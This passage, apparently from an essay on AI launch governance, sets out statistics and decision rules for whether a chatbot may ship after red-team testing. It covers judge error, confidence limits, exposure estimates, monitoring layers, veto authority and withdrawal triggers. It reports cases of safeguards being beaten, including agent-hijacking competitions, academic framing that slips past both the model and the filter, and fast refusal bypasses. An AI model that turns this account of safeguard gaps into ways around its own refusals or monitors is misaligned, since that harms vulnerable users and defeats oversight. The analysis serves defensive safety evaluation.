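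Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. The fictional judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If nobody had checked its verdicts, a measured failure rate of 2% would have meant a true rate of about 1.1%. The company had only six flagged conversations, so it read them instead of correcting the rate this way, but a test with thousands of flags needs the correction.

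Companies are most likely to leave out the last row of the table. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compares AI red teams with those in computer security, where testers and the organisations they test have duties to each other, including the organisation's duty to tell the testers what happened to their findings. AI red teams often lack such arrangements. The report should name the person who has to answer the clinician's objection and include the answer.

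### Six failures, then none

Six failures in 300 is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. After the fix there were no failures, and an executive might reasonably ask whether the problem is gone. The statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand answered a similar question in medicine in 1983. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they stressed that seeing no events isn't enough to conclude that there is no risk.

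If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 300 independent conversations all pass is (1 − *p*)^300. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 0.99%

At 95% confidence, the product could therefore still fail in almost one conversation in 100. When a test finds no failures, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of conversations tested. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

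The company needs 299 conversations to establish a 1% limit on the failure rate if none fails, but 473 if one does. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing trained software agents, suggests adding trials only while the target still looks reachable. That saves money, but the company has to set the stopping rule in advance, because the limit will be too low if it keeps testing until the results look good.

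The fix probably helped. If it had changed nothing, the chance that all six failures would fall in the first 300 conversations rather than the second 300 would be about 1.5%. This assumes the new conversations were as hard as the old ones. Replaying the original 300 would have provided weaker evidence, as OpenAI's rerun of GAO's requests did.

The judge misses one failure in ten, which raises the 0.99% limit to about 1.1%. The limit would also be higher if the 300 conversations had come from only 30 scenarios, with ten conversations each, because conversations in the same scenario tend to turn out alike. With a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction would make them worth about 158 independent conversations, and the limit would rise from 0.99% to roughly 1.9%.

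### How many failures a week?

A 1% limit may be fine for a product with a thousand users and terrible for one with a hundred million. To estimate the number of failures, the company can multiply three things:

weekly failures = conversations × share resembling the test × failure rate

Suppose the fictional chatbot will have 10 million conversations a week. The company knows that figure fairly well and has tested the failure rate. It doesn't know how many users will have conversations like those in the test.

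| Share resembling the test | Such conversations per week | Failures at 2% (before the fix) | Failures at 1% (upper limit after the fix) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the worst rate that the test leaves plausible, not a forecast. The uncertainty about users is much larger than the uncertainty about the model. Running ten times as many tests could cut the upper limit tenfold, but the answer varies a thousandfold depending on the unknown share. At this point the company would learn more from studying real conversations than from another round of red teaming.

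The estimate also leaves out failures in conversations that don't resemble the test, and test prompts often differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. On a standard measure of shared wording, the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, but nobody has published a large enough collection of those to check.

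### Five rules for deciding

| Rule | Best argument | Main weakness | Known use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed failure threshold | It is clear and hard to bend after the test | It ignores how many people will meet the failure | No known company rule for refusals; Common Sense Media sets one for its ratings |
| No worse than the previous model | Holding back an equally safe model protects nobody | A bad predecessor sets a low bar | Anthropic for some filters; OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor |
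| Limit on expected harm | It counts both frequency and severity | The inputs are partly guesses | No known company rule for chatbot launches |
| Required attacker effort | It measures what deters a deliberate attacker | One person can find a method and share it with everyone | No known launch rule; the UK AI Security Institute measures effort |
| Safety case judged by reviewers | It can combine every kind of evidence | It is only as good as the reviewers are independent | Google for models at certain capability levels; OpenAI for training runs |

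The fictional product narrowly passes a fixed threshold of 1%. With 290 clean conversations instead of 300, its upper limit would have been 1.03% and it would have failed. A threshold also has to allow for the judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows how to convert a limit on real failures into a limit on flagged conversations. If a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, a 1% limit on real failures becomes a limit of about 2.9% on flags. Without that adjustment, a product that never failed would still be flagged in 2% of conversations, twice the 1% limit.

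Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how bad a wrong decision would be. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe launch is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. The regulator would then need 915 attempts without a failure before approving a launch. The company's 300 would shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of only about 4.5.

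Better testers can provide the same evidence with fewer tests. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign failed to break a model, the odds that the model is acceptable would rise ninefold. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure would raise those odds only by a factor of 1.5. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a test informative.

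A company could release a product that fails twice as often as the old one and still call it "no worse than the previous model." If the old product failed in six of 300 conversations and the new one failed in 12, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with reasonable reliability takes about 3,700 attempts on each model. The comparison also requires the same test and the same judge for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues liken using different ones to a drug trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

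The rule can still detect a clear decline, as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra did. But according to CBS News, OpenAI also said the newer model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests the company had some absolute standard as well.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could set a limit on expected harm. In its example, an imaginary developer worries that beginners will use its assistant to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many people a year would try, how long they would persist, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Red teamers then measure how much time the safeguards add to an attacker's work, and a separate team measures how long it takes to get round an account ban. The developer adds the two times together. Because the extra time lowers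 an attacker's chance of success, the developer can use the total to estimate expected harm per year.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Other industries still accept such estimates. British safety regulators, for example, generally let an industrial activity expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death of at most one in 10,000, and they expect operators to reduce smaller risks where the cost is reasonable. But those industries have decades of accident records. The company with the fictional chatbot can't yet say whether to expect one failure a week or a thousand, or how many would lead to an injury.

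Requiring that a refusal take a minimum amount of effort to break makes sense against someone planning an attack, but it's the wrong rule for this product. A distressed user might reach by accident the same reply that took a tester nine hours to get.

A safety case can bring these measures together. The company would have to argue, with evidence, that its scenarios resemble real conversations, that the tested filters match the launched ones, and that the remaining failures are rare enough to accept. The clinician's objection would then count against the claim that one-day tests represent use over several weeks. But a long, well-organised document may too easily persuade reviewers who want to launch. A sensible compromise is to require a safety case but set a few numerical limits beforehand that no argument can override. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early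 2027, according to thezvi, and it could set such limits for all three.

### Should one grave failure block a launch?

Some people would never accept a product that had described a suicide method or helped with a weapon even once in testing. Averages do hide such failures. A product that fails once in 1,000 tests has an excellent average, but if that failure is a usable plan for mass murder, the other 999 replies don't make up for it.

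Taken literally, though, the rule would keep every leading chatbot off the market. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 leading models. Hijacking an agent differs from getting past a refusal, but no published result shows a refusal system withstanding that much effort either. Companies are also more likely to pass if they test less. A product that fails in 0.5% of conversations would have an 86% chance of passing a test of 30 conversations, but only a 22% chance of passing a test of 300.

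Aviation regulators tie the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. They expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause such a failure. Nobody can demonstrate a rate that low by testing a chatbot. Even if 100,000 independent attempts were feasible, a product with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 would pass them all 37% of the time. Kaur concludes that, for the gravest harms, companies have to rely on other evidence, which could include proof that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

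Kaur's calculations also support taking single failures seriously. With 520 attempts, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result whenever the suspected failure rate is below about 0.13%. So a confirmed grave failure should stop a launch until the company has found the cause, fixed it and had new testers try again. The company should not have to prove that the failure can never recur, because no test can prove that. Under this rule, the two replies that described methods would have stopped the fictional launch, even if the overall limit had been 5%.

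### Can monitoring make up for weak refusals?

OpenAI argues that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them, because if one fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it or raise an alert. For example, if refusals fail in 2% of conversations and a filter independently misses 10% of harmful replies, harmful replies get through in 0.2% of conversations.

That assumes the model and the filter fail independently, and they often won't. A request presented as academic work may get past both. If the filter misses half of the replies that got past the model's refusals, 1% get through, five times as many. A company should therefore test the filter on conversations where the model has already failed to refuse, rather than on a general collection of harmful text.

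Monitoring also needs time to work. Clymer and colleagues assume that a beginner would need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm, which gives a developer a chance to notice and ban the account. They acknowledge that their approach doesn't suit faster harms. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours. Monitoring can compensate for weak refusals when an attacker needs many answers over several days, but it does much less for a suicidal user, who may be harmed by a single reply at night.

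Stronger filters also block more legitimate conversations, and the company can estimate how many in the same way it estimates failures. The fictional fix raised wrongful refusals by 0.1 percentage points, or about 10,000 conversations a week. If one conversation in 1,000 resembles the test, the fix prevents roughly 100 failures a week or more, with up to 100 wrongful refusals for each failure prevented. If only one in 100,000 does, there are about 10,000 wrongful refusals for each. Many people would accept 100 wrongful refusals to prevent one response that encourages suicide, but 10,000 would be harder to defend, particularly if some of the people refused were asking how to help a friend. The company might do better to apply the stricter behaviour only to conversations that already mention self-harm.

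### Who should hold the veto?

The people running a launch know the product best, but they are also responsible for its release date and revenue. A head of safety has the expertise to object but usually reports to the same chief executive as they do. Directors are under less of this pressure, but they may hear only what management tells them, as OpenAI's directors found in 2022.

Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested delays twice and caused others by asking for more information. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

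The committee has evidently used its power, but the dates and reasons aren't public. Not For Private Gain points out that its members are part-time and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the board of the company it oversees. Such a committee can judge a good report but would struggle to discover that a report had left something out.

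Outside assessors could help with that. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's new assessors will see source code, training data and monitoring systems. They will publish findings, but ITPro doesn't mention any power to stop a launch. If assessors had that power, a company that chooses and pays them could avoid strict ones. OpenAI has said it supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which might make that harder.

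The most workable arrangement is probably to let the head of safety stop a launch without anyone else's approval, and to let only the board committee overrule that decision, in writing. The red team should be able to send its report directly to the committee. An executive could still argue for launching, but couldn't hide the objection from the committee by leaving it out of a summary.

### Limited launches, minors and withdrawal

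A company can release a chatbot to a limited group first. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 to selected customers, according to The AZB's *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out GPT-6 as AI Safety Concerns Grow*. For the fictional chatbot, a small launch would mainly help the company measure the unknown share of conversations that resemble the test. With 1% of the expected traffic, or 100,000 conversations a week, the company would see about 100 of these a week if the share is one in 1,000 and about one if it is one in 100,000, so it could tell those cases apart within a week.

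We would learn much less about the failure rate from a hundred relevant conversations, because at a failure rate of 1% only about one would fail. The first users may also differ from later ones. A trial with business customers, for example, will include few lonely teenagers.

The fictional test used adult accounts, so it provides no direct evidence about teenagers, who may phrase requests differently and have different settings. The company could launch for adults while it tests separately for minors, or keep minors out of the riskiest features, as Meta did with its AI characters. Either option requires the company to identify minors. If it expects 50,000 teenagers to try the product and its age check catches 80% of them, 10,000 will still use the adult version, so the exposure estimate has to include them.

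Every change to the model, system prompt or filters makes the old result less reliable. After an update, the company should rerun a fixed set of conversations to catch old failures, then let testers look for new ones. It should run each conversation in the fixed set more than once, because results can vary between tries. Larsen found that for about 7.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a single try gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 tries. Three tries reduced that to about 5%.

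The company should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the product. OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how easily a company can put off such decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't specify safeguards for models with critical capabilities, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model had such capabilities. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then designated Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without having updated the framework, and had to improvise.

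A useful trigger specifies a number, a person and a deadline. Suppose staff at the fictional company review 1,000 relevant conversations each week. If the true failure rate were 1%, they would find 18 or more failures in only about one week in 70. The company could therefore require the head of safety to restore the previous version within a day of staff finding 18 or more failures in a week, unless the board committee objected. A credible report of a death or serious injury, or a bypass method that spreads online, should start an immediate review regardless of the count.

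The deadline should depend on how quickly the harm can happen. Clymer and colleagues give their imaginary developer a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a general bypass method appeared, so a month was soon enough. They call the month arbitrary. It would be far too long for a chatbot that had started encouraging self-harm. A company running such a chatbot needs an earlier version ready to restore, and it should practise the switch before launch.
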